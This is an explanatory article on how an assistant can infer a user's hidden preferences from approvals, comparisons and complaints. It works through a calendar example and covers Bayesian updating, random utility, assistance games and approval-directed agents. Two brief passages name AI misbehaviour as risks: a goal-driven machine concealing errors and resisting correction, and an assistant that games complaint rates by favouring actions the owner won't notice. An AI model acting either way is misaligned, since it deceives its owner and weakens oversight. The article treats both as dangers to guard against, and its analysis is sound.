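# Inferring a user's hidden preferences from approvals and complaints

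## What does it mean to treat a user's preferences as hidden?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they say and do. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, psychologists when they build attitude scales from questionnaires, and designers of software assistants when a program has to act for someone who never listed everything they want. The usual approach assumes that a preference is a quantity that nobody can observe but that produces the behaviour. The modeller writes down how it would produce the behaviour, then estimates the preference from the behaviour observed.

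An assistant often has little evidence of what a user prefers. It either asks permission to do something and gets a yes or a no, or acts without asking, and the user sometimes complains afterwards.

### The calendar assistant

Suppose a program can move a user's meetings. On Tuesday evening, it finds that moving Wednesday's budget meeting from 9:00 to 14:00 would clear the morning. It can ask first, move the meeting without asking, or leave the calendar alone. The best choice depends on whether the user would rather have a free morning or a schedule that doesn't change, and the calendar doesn't show that preference.

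The *principal* is the person the assistant acts for, here the owner of the calendar. The principal is usually also the user, the person typing, but when a secretary operates the program for a director, the director is the principal. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study the harder case of a machine that serves several principals with different aims, each of whom may have a reason to mislead it, while a single owner has much less reason to.

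The *latent preference* is how much the owner values clear mornings against a stable schedule. The assistant never sees it and has to infer it. An *approval* is the owner's yes or no to an action the assistant has proposed but not yet taken ("Shall I move the budget meeting to 14:00?"). A *complaint* is negative feedback after the assistant has acted, such as "Why is the budget meeting at two?" Some owners say nothing and drag the meeting back to 9:00, which is an indirect complaint.

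A *persona* is a short description of a user that can be used to predict their behaviour in new situations. *PrefIx* (2026), which uses simulated users to study how agents adapt to people, includes one persona who wants the agent to act within its remit without being prompted each time, and another who wants it to wait for explicit approval. The first would find the question about the budget meeting tiresome, while the second would be annoyed if the agent didn't ask it.

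*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes explicit preferences, which the user states and the agent can use without further inference, from implicit ones, which the agent has to infer from behaviour or context. But stated preferences can also require inference. "Keep my mornings free" doesn't specify whether the rule covers the user's boss, or a meeting that twelve people have already rearranged once. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), on assistants that must decide whether to stay silent or step in, treats the relevant preferences as latent throughout: they differ between users, depend on context and may change as the user interacts with the assistant.

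### From answers back to preferences

A model of this kind includes the user's hidden preferences and a rule for how those preferences produce approvals and complaints. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the approvals and complaints.

Suppose every owner is either a clearer, who wants free mornings, or a keeper, who wants meetings to stay where they are. Before any signal arrives, the assistant gives a 40% chance that its owner is a clearer and a 60% chance that the owner is a keeper. These starting probabilities are the *prior*, and they typically come from data about other people. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), on learning preferences from few choices, treats historical data about the population and the user's own observed choices as separate sources of information.

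Suppose a clearer approves a proposal like the budget one 90% of the time, and a keeper approves it 30% of the time, because the new slot happens to suit or because the keeper isn't paying attention. Each percentage is a *likelihood*, the probability of a signal given a preference. I assumed both values; a fuller model would derive them from how much the owner stands to gain.

The owner says yes. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales so that the results add up to one:

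$$P(\text{clearer} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.54} \approx 0.67$$

Of 100 owners, 36 of the 40 clearers and 18 of the 60 keepers say yes, so 36 of the 54 who say yes, or 67%, are clearers. This 67% is the *posterior*, the assistant's probability that the owner is a clearer after the evidence so far, and it becomes the prior for the next signal. If the owner turns down a similar second proposal, the probability drops to about 22%, below the initial 40%. The no outweighs the yes because a keeper is seven times as likely as a clearer to refuse (70% against 10%), while a clearer is only three times as likely as a keeper to accept.

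The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent given the preference, which is false if the owner refuses the second proposal out of irritation at the first. The result also depends on the likelihoods. If keepers also said yes 90% of the time, because they click through every dialog box, the yes would carry no information about the preference.

Working systems have far more than two hypotheses. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps a separate probability for each of many small preferences, which in one domain are about breakfast. It also prompts a language model to grade, from 0 to 10, how consistent a candidate profile is with all of the user's responses. This grade can partly replace a likelihood, but it is not a probability, and counting an 8 twice as much as a 4 is a further assumption.

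### Random utility

The idea of a hidden scale behind inconsistent answers is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer, comparing the same pair of things on different occasions, gives different judgments. He supposed that each thing (a handwriting specimen, say) produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever impression is higher at that moment. The proportion of times that A beats B then gives the distance between their typical values. In his simplest case

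$$S_A - S_B = 1.4142\,x_{AB}$$

where $x_{AB}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion on a normal curve. An observer who picks A half the time puts the two at the same point. One who picks A 76% of the time puts them about one unit apart, the unit being the spread of a single impression. Oddly enough, the inconsistency is what makes the measurement possible: an observer who picked A every time would reveal the order and nothing about the distance.

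Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim that it really existed. *Beyond expert users* (2026) raises a related doubt by proposing, in its full title, that agents should help users construct preferences, not just elicit them.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce came at choice from another side, with an axiom: the relative odds of picking one option over another stay the same when further options become available. It follows that the chance of picking an option is its own weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer. The economist Daniel McFadden joined the two lines of work. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that he published in 1974, set out what became the standard practical model. Each option has a utility $U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $V_j$ depends on measurable features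 and $\varepsilon_j$ is random, and the person takes the option with the highest total. With one particular distribution for the random part, Luce's formula comes out:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the same mathematics describes randomness in the choices of one person whose tastes fluctuate and of people drawn at random from a population with fixed but differing tastes. The distinction matters for the calendar assistant. A 70% approval rate across a population could mean that every owner wavers, or that seven owners in ten always approve and three never do. In the second case, a single answer shows which group an owner belongs to.

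Luce's axiom also has a well-known flaw, which McFadden illustrates with a bicycle and a pony. If someone is equally likely to choose either, adding a second bicycle that differs only in colour should leave the pony with half the choices and each bicycle with a quarter. The formula instead gives each option a third. An assistant that relies on the formula has the same problem when it offers 14:00, 14:15 and "leave it where it is", because the first two options are nearly the same. An indifferent owner will choose "leave it" more often than the formula predicts, so the assistant will overestimate the owner's attachment to 9:00.

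A model can predict behaviour closely and still have the preferences wrong. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (ACCESS Magazine, 2002), McFadden recalls forecasting use of San Francisco's BART railway before it opened. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team modelled individual travellers from survey data and forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But he adds that they were to some extent right for the wrong reasons, having overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. Such errors are a problem for anyone who wants to act on the inferred preferences in a new situation.

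### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward, which is a numerical score. The inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Early versions assumed that the person acts optimally. Later versions allow for mistakes by making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as in Luce's formula.

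*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful machine. The first is that a robot that learned and adopted the reward of someone making morning coffee would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot pursue the person's reward on the person's behalf. The second, more fundamental problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person behaves efficiently, but someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is not teaching it very well.

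Their alternative is a game between a human (or "principal") and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. A parameter $\theta$ determines the reward function. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. Both act, observe each other's actions, and share the human's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the current state of the world and the robot's posterior over $\theta$ are enough for optimal play, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

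Their office-supplies example shows what changes when the human knows that a learner is watching. Let $\theta$ be the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ values the two almost equally. With no robot watching, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that began with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, and assumed the human had simply made the most valuable pair, would conclude that $\theta$ lies somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

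The owner of a calendar might refuse to let an assistant move the budget meeting this Wednesday, even if the move is convenient, to stop the assistant from making a habit of it. An assistant that concludes the move was inconvenient this Wednesday has misread the refusal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's belief matters strategically to the human because it may affect what the robot does. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made larger games of this type solvable and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In their solutions, the human teaches through actions and the robot interprets those actions as teaching.

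### Approval, choice, informed preference and welfare

The human in an assistance game is assumed to know $\theta$. Real users may not know it, in which case "what the user wants" can mean at least four things.

Suppose an assistant proposes moving Wednesday's budget meeting from 9:00 to 14:00, and the calendar's owner *approves*. Approval requires only that 14:00 is acceptable, or that refusing is more trouble than it is worth. The owner would *choose* 16:00 if free to pick any time. Neither the owner nor the assistant knows that the finance director leaves at noon on Wednesdays. If the owner knew this, they would keep the meeting at 9:00, which is their *informed preference*. Even that may not be best for the owner's *welfare*. Someone who has worked through lunch all week might be best off with no meeting on Wednesday, yet still prefer, knowing all the facts, to get the budget over with.

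Which of the four an assistant estimates depends on the likelihood it assumes. A yes is evidence about welfare if the assistant assumes that owners tend to approve what is good for them, but much weaker evidence if it assumes only that they approve what they can live with. Owners could give the same yes under either assumption, so the assistant can't tell from the answer alone which one is right.

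Economists have often treated choice as a fair guide to self-interest, and McFadden's article defends a weakened version of that view. He notes that people are more sensitive to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars, though both cost money. But people also adopt rules of thumb that keep them from acting too far against their own interest, so simple models are often approximately right. This argument is more reassuring for a commuter who makes the same trip every day than for an owner who answers an unfamiliar question from a program between two calls.

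### Approval as a target

Despite these gaps, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 that a machine aim directly for approval, rather than treat it as a substitute for the other three. *Approval directed agents*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a person, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A machine in an assistance game would instead use approval as evidence about the reward.

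The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so a chess move that is excellent for reasons Hugh would never see gets a low rating. The advantage is that nobody has to write down Hugh's goals in advance. A machine with a fixed and slightly wrong goal may have reason to conceal the error and resist correction, whereas Arthur can change even his own decision procedure if Hugh would approve of the change. Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder, because if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and somebody notices. This is an argument from the design, not a test of a working system. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without spending his day rating their actions.

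How Hugh rates actions can change what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give an unnecessary detour 0.995, because needless caution does so little harm, Arthur takes the detour. A yes or no can't express these differences in degree. If an owner would approve 99 moves out of 100 but the hundredth would wreck a negotiation, the owner needs some way to express how bad that move is.

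Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines approval in Christiano's sense as how far the operator would consider an action good "upon reflection", which brings it close to informed preference. Another of his essays on Arbital compares approval with two similar targets, the action the user would tell the machine to take and the one the user would prefer it to take, and notes that all three concern short-term, instrumental preferences. None of them targets lifetime welfare. So even an approval-directed calendar assistant has something hidden to infer, namely what its owner would say about the budget meeting after proper thought, and a hasty yes is only evidence of that.

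Reflecting for a very long time might change what Hugh cares about, so Christiano suggests limiting it to a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. He also accepts that Hugh may rate an action highly because he does not understand it. He proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's errors. This helps only if Hugh can judge the steps better than he can judge the action. Christiano also lists among his main open questions whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour somewhere inside it.

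## What does a yes or a no reveal about a preference?

The approval rates of the clearer (90%) and the keeper (30%) were assumptions. A fuller model derives these rates from the preference itself. The simplest such model treats each answer as the flip of a coin whose weighting depends on what the owner wants. It is called the *Bernoulli approval model* because statisticians call a single random yes-or-no outcome a Bernoulli trial.

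### From a proposal to a probability

The model starts from the *features* of the proposed action, meaning measurable facts about it that the owner might care about. For the budget meeting, take the hours of free morning that the move creates (3), the number of colleagues who would have to rearrange their day (4), and whether the owner gets less than a day's notice (yes, so 1). The latent preference is a weight for each feature. Suppose this owner's weights are 0.9 per free hour, −0.2 per colleague and −0.6 for short notice. The utility of the move is then

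$$u = 0.9 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.3$$

A positive utility doesn't guarantee a yes, because the owner may want more than a marginal improvement before agreeing to any change. Let $b$ be the line between proposals the owner would rather accept and proposals the owner would rather refuse, and put it at 0.5 for this owner. The move clears the line by 0.8. A logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, turns that margin into a probability:

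$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\left(\frac{u-b}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the noise parameter $s$ is 1, the owner approves with probability 0.69. The owner approves a proposal exactly on the line half the time.

The assistant has to infer the weights from the owner's answers. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), which models markets where participants propose matches to one another, shows how to do this for a logistic acceptance curve. The weights are chosen to make the observed answers probable, with a penalty on large weights so that a few answers can't push them to extremes. Each answer's influence on the weights is proportional to the gap between the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the predicted probability of a yes. If the assistant predicted 0.69, the gap is 0.31 for a yes and 0.69 in the other direction for a no, so the more surprising answer changes the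 estimate more.

The line between what a user accepts and what they reject can move. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models users who accept or reject an AI's changes to a design, and lets the line shift with the distance between the proposed design and the current one. Similarly, a calendar owner might reject a plan that rearranges the whole week because it would take too long to check. An assistant that assumes a fixed line would attribute that refusal to the owner's tastes.

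### Noise and lapses

The noise parameter $s$ controls how sharply the answers follow the preference. With $s = 0.25$, the owner in the example approves the move 96% of the time, and the answers depend almost entirely on which side of the line a move falls. With $s = 4$, the owner approves it 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Doubling the weights, the line and the noise together leaves every probability unchanged, so modellers usually fix the noise at 1 and measure the weights in that unit.

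Noise in this sense shrinks as the stakes grow. An owner who wavers over a marginal move will hardly ever approve a disastrous one. But people also click the wrong button, or answer without reading, and these mistakes happen however bad the proposal is. A *lapse rate* $\lambda$ allows for them:

$$P(\text{yes}) = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma\left(\frac{u-b}{s}\right) + \lambda g$$

where $g$ is how often a lapse comes out as a yes.

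Even a small lapse rate can greatly weaken the evidence from a single answer. Suppose a clearer would approve some drastic proposal 90% of the time and a keeper one time in a thousand. Without lapses, a single yes multiplies the odds that the owner is a clearer by 900. If 5% of all answers are reflex approvals, it multiplies them by only about 18, because most keepers who say yes do so without thinking. The lapse rate therefore limits how much any one answer can prove, and the limit is tighter for owners who approve out of habit.

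### What a few answers are worth

It is easier to see how evidence accumulates if the features are left out, and the only unknown is how readily an owner approves one kind of proposal. Suppose half of all owners are lenient and approve 80% of such proposals, while the other half are strict and approve 30%. The owner answers yes, yes, no. The posterior probability that this owner is lenient is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.128}{0.191} \approx 0.67$$

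The equal priors cancel. The probability rises from 50% to 73% after the first answer and 88% after the second, then falls to 67% after the third. The same three answers in any other order would also give 67%. The assistant can also predict the fourth answer by averaging over the two types, which gives a 64% chance of a yes.

Owners may not come in exactly two types. If the approval rate $q$ could be anything between 0 and 1, the usual prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}$. It is easy to update because each yes adds one to $\alpha$ and each no adds one to $\beta$. A flat prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, has both at 1. After 8 approvals in 10, the posterior has $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 3$. Its mean is 9/12, or 0.75, slightly below the raw 80% because the flat prior is equivalent to one additional yes and one additional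 no. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.48 to 0.94.

That is a wide range for ten interruptions. To fix a rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, at the conventional 95% confidence, takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

answers. At one question per working day, this is about a year of asking, for a single kind of proposal and on the assumption that the owner's rate doesn't change in the meantime. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number.

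However, an assistant rarely needs to know the rate that precisely. After 8 approvals in 10, the same posterior gives a 97% probability that the owner approves such moves more often than not. Ten answers are plenty if the decision depends only on that, but far too few to establish that the owner would welcome 19 moves in 20 and the assistant can stop asking.

### Learning from fewer answers

The flat prior ignores what is known about other people. Suppose that approval rates among earlier owners cluster around 80%, following a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 4$. With this as the prior, 8 approvals in 10 give a mean of 0.80 and a 95% range of about 0.64 to 0.92, which is roughly 60% as wide as under the flat prior. Statisticians call this sharing strength across users. It makes the estimates less accurate for unusual users. An owner who approves 3 proposals in 10 gets an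 estimate of 63% under this prior, against 33% under the flat one, and would have to refuse many more proposals before the estimate came close to their true approval rate.

If users fall into latent types, an answer about one kind of proposal also bears on others. With eight equally common types and error-free answers, three questions could identify an owner's type, provided that each question split the remaining types in half. The assistant would then know how the owner felt about matters it had never raised. Karzand and Bresler (2025), in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, analysed a setting of this sort in which both users and items belong to hidden types, users answer "like" or "dislike", and the system can recommend an item to the same user only once. They proved a lower bound on the number of disliked recommendations that any algorithm must make, and gave an algorithm that comes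 within a logarithmic factor of it. They also found that over a short period it is better to leave some preferences unlearned. For example, an assistant needn't find out how its owner feels about overnight flights if the owner never travels. Their model assumes noiseless feedback, though, so it overstates how well any method that sorts people by a few answers would work when answers contain errors.

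How much an answer reveals also depends on the question. In a logistic model, the information an answer carries about the weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. This is 0.25 for an evenly balanced question, 0.09 if the assistant is 90% sure of a yes, and 0.01 if it is 99% sure. Other things being equal, about 25 approvals at 99% certainty carry as much information as one answer to an evenly balanced question. *From Preference to Reciprocity* bases its rule for choosing the next proposal on this quantity. A calendar assistant therefore faces a trade-off, because it will learn very little if it proposes only what its owner will almost certainly accept, even though doing so will make it seem very competent.

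*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) studies which explanations of a Sudoku step people find easiest to follow, by showing them two at a time and asking which is better. The smaller explanation isn't always easier. In the paper's example, one that uses eight known cells and one rule is easier than one that uses four cells and three rules. The standard method for generating pairs often produced a second explanation that was no better than the first in any respect, so the answer was predictable. The researchers required the second explanation to be better in at least one respect, and steered the questions towards aspects that seemed important or that earlier questions had neglected. Their method produced better explanations than the standard one with both artificial and real users.

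Even a good question leaves open which feature of the options produced the answer. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the reason was small classes or the liberal arts, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as a plausible cause. In the language-model representations they used, options can differ in 4,096 dimensions. To narrow the possible causes, they had a language model list reasons for choosing either side of many pairs, then condensed these into ten or so named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, they showed people what the model would infer about their preferences and let them correct the inference.

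The test involved 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Models restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random ones, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. A calendar assistant could use the same idea by asking, after a yes, "Is that because it frees your morning?" The question takes the owner a few more seconds to answer, but it separates explanations that several more approvals might not.

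### Five questions to a new user

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined these ideas. A *cold start* occurs when an assistant has no history of the user. The user's request may be clear, but a physical therapist and a patient with no medical background who both ask "What is the best way to treat lower back pain?" want very different answers, and neither is likely to explain what they want unprompted.

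The CAPE system first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, it starts from the population pattern, asks about one preference, updates by Bayes' rule, and uses the result to choose the next question. It can choose the question with the greatest expected *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's whole profile, or it can ask about the most uncertain preference. After the last question, CAPE predicts the entire profile, including preferences it never asked about.

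Bose and colleagues tried two models of the population. The first assigns each user to one of several types, as in the lenient and strict example. The second uses linear regression to predict each preference from the ones the user has already revealed, and it did better on every dataset.

In one illustration of CAPE, two users answer a question about conversational tone on a scale from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer). One answers 5 and the other answers 1. CAPE's next question is about humour for the first user and formal definitions for the second. A rival system, a language model the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, gives both users a question about academic citations, on which neither has an opinion.

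The test covered 100 problems in each of four domains (medicine, mathematics, common sense and social situations), with 50 simulated users per problem. For each problem, a user might have any of 20 to 30 preferences about the answer, and CAPE modelled the 15 most relevant. Users cared about two to four preferences on average. Each system could ask five questions. A language model then wrote an answer to fit the predicted profile, and the same model graded how well it suited the user. Scores run from 0, for an answer written with no information about the user, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile.

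| Domain | No questions, population average | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social situations | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues lead with the comparison between CAPE, which averages 80.8, and the reinforcement learning system, which averages 68.5. The baseline in the first column deserves at least as much attention. An assistant that asked nothing and assumed that every user had average preferences would have averaged about 75.5. CAPE's five questions therefore added roughly five points, and the reinforcement learning system scored below the baseline in three of the four domains.

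The choice of questions also mattered less than one might expect. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones. But when Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. So in this test, a few answers helped mostly because the system had learned what else tends to be true of people who give them.

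Approvals will probably reveal less than the simulated users' replies did, for two reasons. The simulated users chose a level on a scale or said they had no strong preference, and either reply carries more information than a yes or no. They also answered consistently. Bose and colleagues did not test noisy and inconsistent answers, which they acknowledge real users give.

### Labels of known reliability

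Another way to economise is to skip the weights altogether and ask only whether a particular action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, did this for programs that learn to play simple games while a person labels their moves "right" or "wrong". Unlike an approval, such a label comes after the action, but the arithmetic would be the same for either. They assumed that the person knows the right answer, and that the label matches it with probability $C$. Let $D$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action had an even chance of being good before any labels arrived, then

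$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

The formula is Bayes' rule. With $C = 0.8$, a good action is four times as likely as a bad one to get a "right" label, so each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by four, and each "wrong" label divides them by four. Starting from even odds, three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. With $C = 0.7$, the same surplus gives 0.93. With $C = 0.5$, the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 a "right" label is evidence that the action is bad.

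The formula uses only the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, so three "right" and no "wrong" give the same result as 23 "right" and 20 "wrong". This is hard to believe. If 80% of labels were correct, a good action should have received about 34 "right" labels out of 43. A near-even split suggests that the person is less reliable than the formula assumes, or that the action is good on some days and bad on others, and the formula allows for neither.

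It also assumes that errors are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose the calendar's owner wrongly believes that the finance director works on Wednesday afternoons. The owner will approve the 14:00 slot this week, next week and the week after, all because of the same mistake. If errors always repeated like this, three approvals would be no more informative than one, and the probability that the move is good would be 0.8 instead of 0.985.

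Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher to compare the rule with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 means no gain over learning without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum. With perfect labels after every move, the rule scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the moves and got 80% of the labels right, the rule still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but trailed in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

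In practice, the assistant doesn't know the value of $C$. Griffith and colleagues found that assuming 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 made the labels almost useless. Assuming 1.0 happened to speed up learning in these games, though they warn that too much trust can lead to bad decisions when labels are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulates eight trainers whose reliability ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. Assuming 0.8 for all of them badly damaged performance, while a version that estimated each trainer's reliability did clearly better. A trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, once the learner knows how reliable each is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same rule for crowds of trainers and also chooses which questions to ask them.

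Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who watched videos of the game and judged each move. The people were better teachers than a simulated expert that knew a winning strategy, although the researchers had set $C$ to 0.7 and expected them to be worse. On one board, the program's average score over a training run was 426 without a teacher, 444 with the simulated expert and 462 with the human teachers. On a second board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. This is probably because the simulated expert called any move that departed from its own strategy wrong, whereas people accepted any of several good moves.

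### Approving one option or choosing between two

People who accept several good moves are marking out a set of acceptable actions, and this is something that approvals do and comparisons don't. The standard model of comparisons takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If a person has to choose between options $A$ and $B$, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B)$$

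*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) points out that this formula is the two-option case of the multinomial formula that McFadden used for travellers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. McFadden also derived his formula from a similar assumption about noise.

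The line $b$ does not appear in it. Suppose that 14:00 has a utility of 1.3 for the owner, as before, and 16:00 has a utility of 2.0, so the owner picks 16:00 with probability 0.67. Now suppose that both utilities drop by 3 because the owner has come to hate afternoon meetings. The owner still picks 16:00 with probability 0.67, but the chance of approving 16:00 when it is offered alone has fallen from 82% to 18%. An assistant that had asked only for comparisons would know that 16:00 is the better slot to offer, but not whether it should offer either.

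Yes-or-no answers can reveal where an owner's line is, but this means every answer depends partly on the owner's strictness. For example, a second owner with the same weights but a line at 2.5 instead of the first owner's 0.5 approves the 14:00 move 23% of the time instead of 69%. An assistant that assumed everyone had the same line would wrongly conclude that the second owner cares less about free mornings. Asking each owner to compare 14:00 with 16:00 would have shown no difference between them. Varying the proposals made to the same owner can largely fix this, because strictness lowers approval of every proposal, while tastes change which proposals do better than others. But it can't separate strictness from a dislike that applies equally to all the proposals.

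*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a toolbox that uses both kinds of answer to adjust robots, such as walking machines and exoskeletons, to their users' liking. Users can compare two gaits or put a single gait into an ordered category, with unknown thresholds separating the categories. With only two categories, the formula for a label reduces to the approval curve above, and the one remaining threshold is the line. The paper assigns more noise to category labels than to comparisons, citing earlier findings that people's numerical scores are less reliable. Those findings may not fully apply to a plain yes or no, which is easier to give than a score.

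The toolbox also accepts suggestions, such as an owner's reply of "No, make it 16:00". It treats a suggestion as a comparison that the suggested option won, but with extra noise, since an exoskeleton user may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. An assistant can get much of the benefit of both kinds of question by offering 14:00, 16:00 and "leave it at 9:00" together. The choice between the two new slots then depends only on the owner's taste, and how often the owner leaves the meeting at 9:00 shows their threshold for approving a move.

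## What do a complaint and the lack of one reveal?

An assistant always gets an answer when it asks first, but often gets no response when it acts without asking. Suppose it moves the budget meeting to 14:00. If the owner writes "Why is the budget meeting at two?", the move was probably a mistake. If the owner writes nothing, the move may have been fine, but the owner may also have been annoyed without saying so, or not have looked at the calendar yet. To interpret either outcome, the assistant needs some idea of how often this owner complains when something is wrong.

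### From an unwelcome action to a complaint

A complaint is the end of a chain: the action was unwelcome, the owner noticed it, and the owner spoke up. Its probability is therefore a product,

$$P(\text{complaint}) = d \times n \times s$$

where $d$ is the share of actions that are unwelcome, $n$ is the chance that the owner notices an unwelcome action, and $s$ is the chance that an owner who has noticed speaks up. The last two together make the *reporting probability*, $r = ns$, which is the chance that a dissatisfied user says so. An owner who would object but hasn't noticed yet counts as dissatisfied here.

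Suppose the assistant moves 100 meetings and gets two complaints. Perhaps two moves were unwelcome and the owner reported both, or perhaps 40 were unwelcome and the owner noticed 20 but mentioned only two. The complaint rate is 2% either way, because $0.02 \times 1 = 0.40 \times 0.05$. In the first case the assistant is doing well, but in the second it has made 38 unwelcome moves it doesn't know about. Another thousand moves would give a more precise estimate of the complaint rate but wouldn't show which case is true.

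The same ambiguity affects comparisons between complaint rates. If the owner complains less about declined invitations than about moved meetings, the assistant may be better at declining invitations, or the owner may never find out about the ones it declined. An assistant that only minimised complaints would favour actions the owner doesn't notice. If complaints become more frequent, the owner's preferences may have changed, or the owner may have become more willing to speak up.

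The chain also leaves out mistaken complaints, such as when the owner blames the assistant for moving a meeting that a colleague moved. Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% chance that an action was unwelcome, and the owner complains about 10% of unwelcome actions. If the owner also complains about 1% of welcome actions, a complaint raises the chance to 81%. If the owner complains about 5% of them, it rises only to 46%. So a complaint from an owner who rarely complains is strong evidence only if the owner complains much less often about welcome actions than unwelcome ones.

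### What silence is worth

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner dislikes a whole kind of action, such as moving meetings on the same day, and the owner never complains about a welcome one. After $k$ such actions and no complaint, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unwelcome} \mid k \text{ silences}) = \frac{0.3\,(1-r)^k}{0.3\,(1-r)^k + 0.7}$$

The result depends heavily on the reporting probability:

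| Reporting probability | After 1 silence | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

Suppose an assistant assumes that the owner has a 0.5 chance of complaining about a move they dislike. After ten moves without a complaint, it will be almost certain that the owner is happy. If the true chance is 0.1, the assistant should still allow a 13% chance that the owner dislikes all ten moves.

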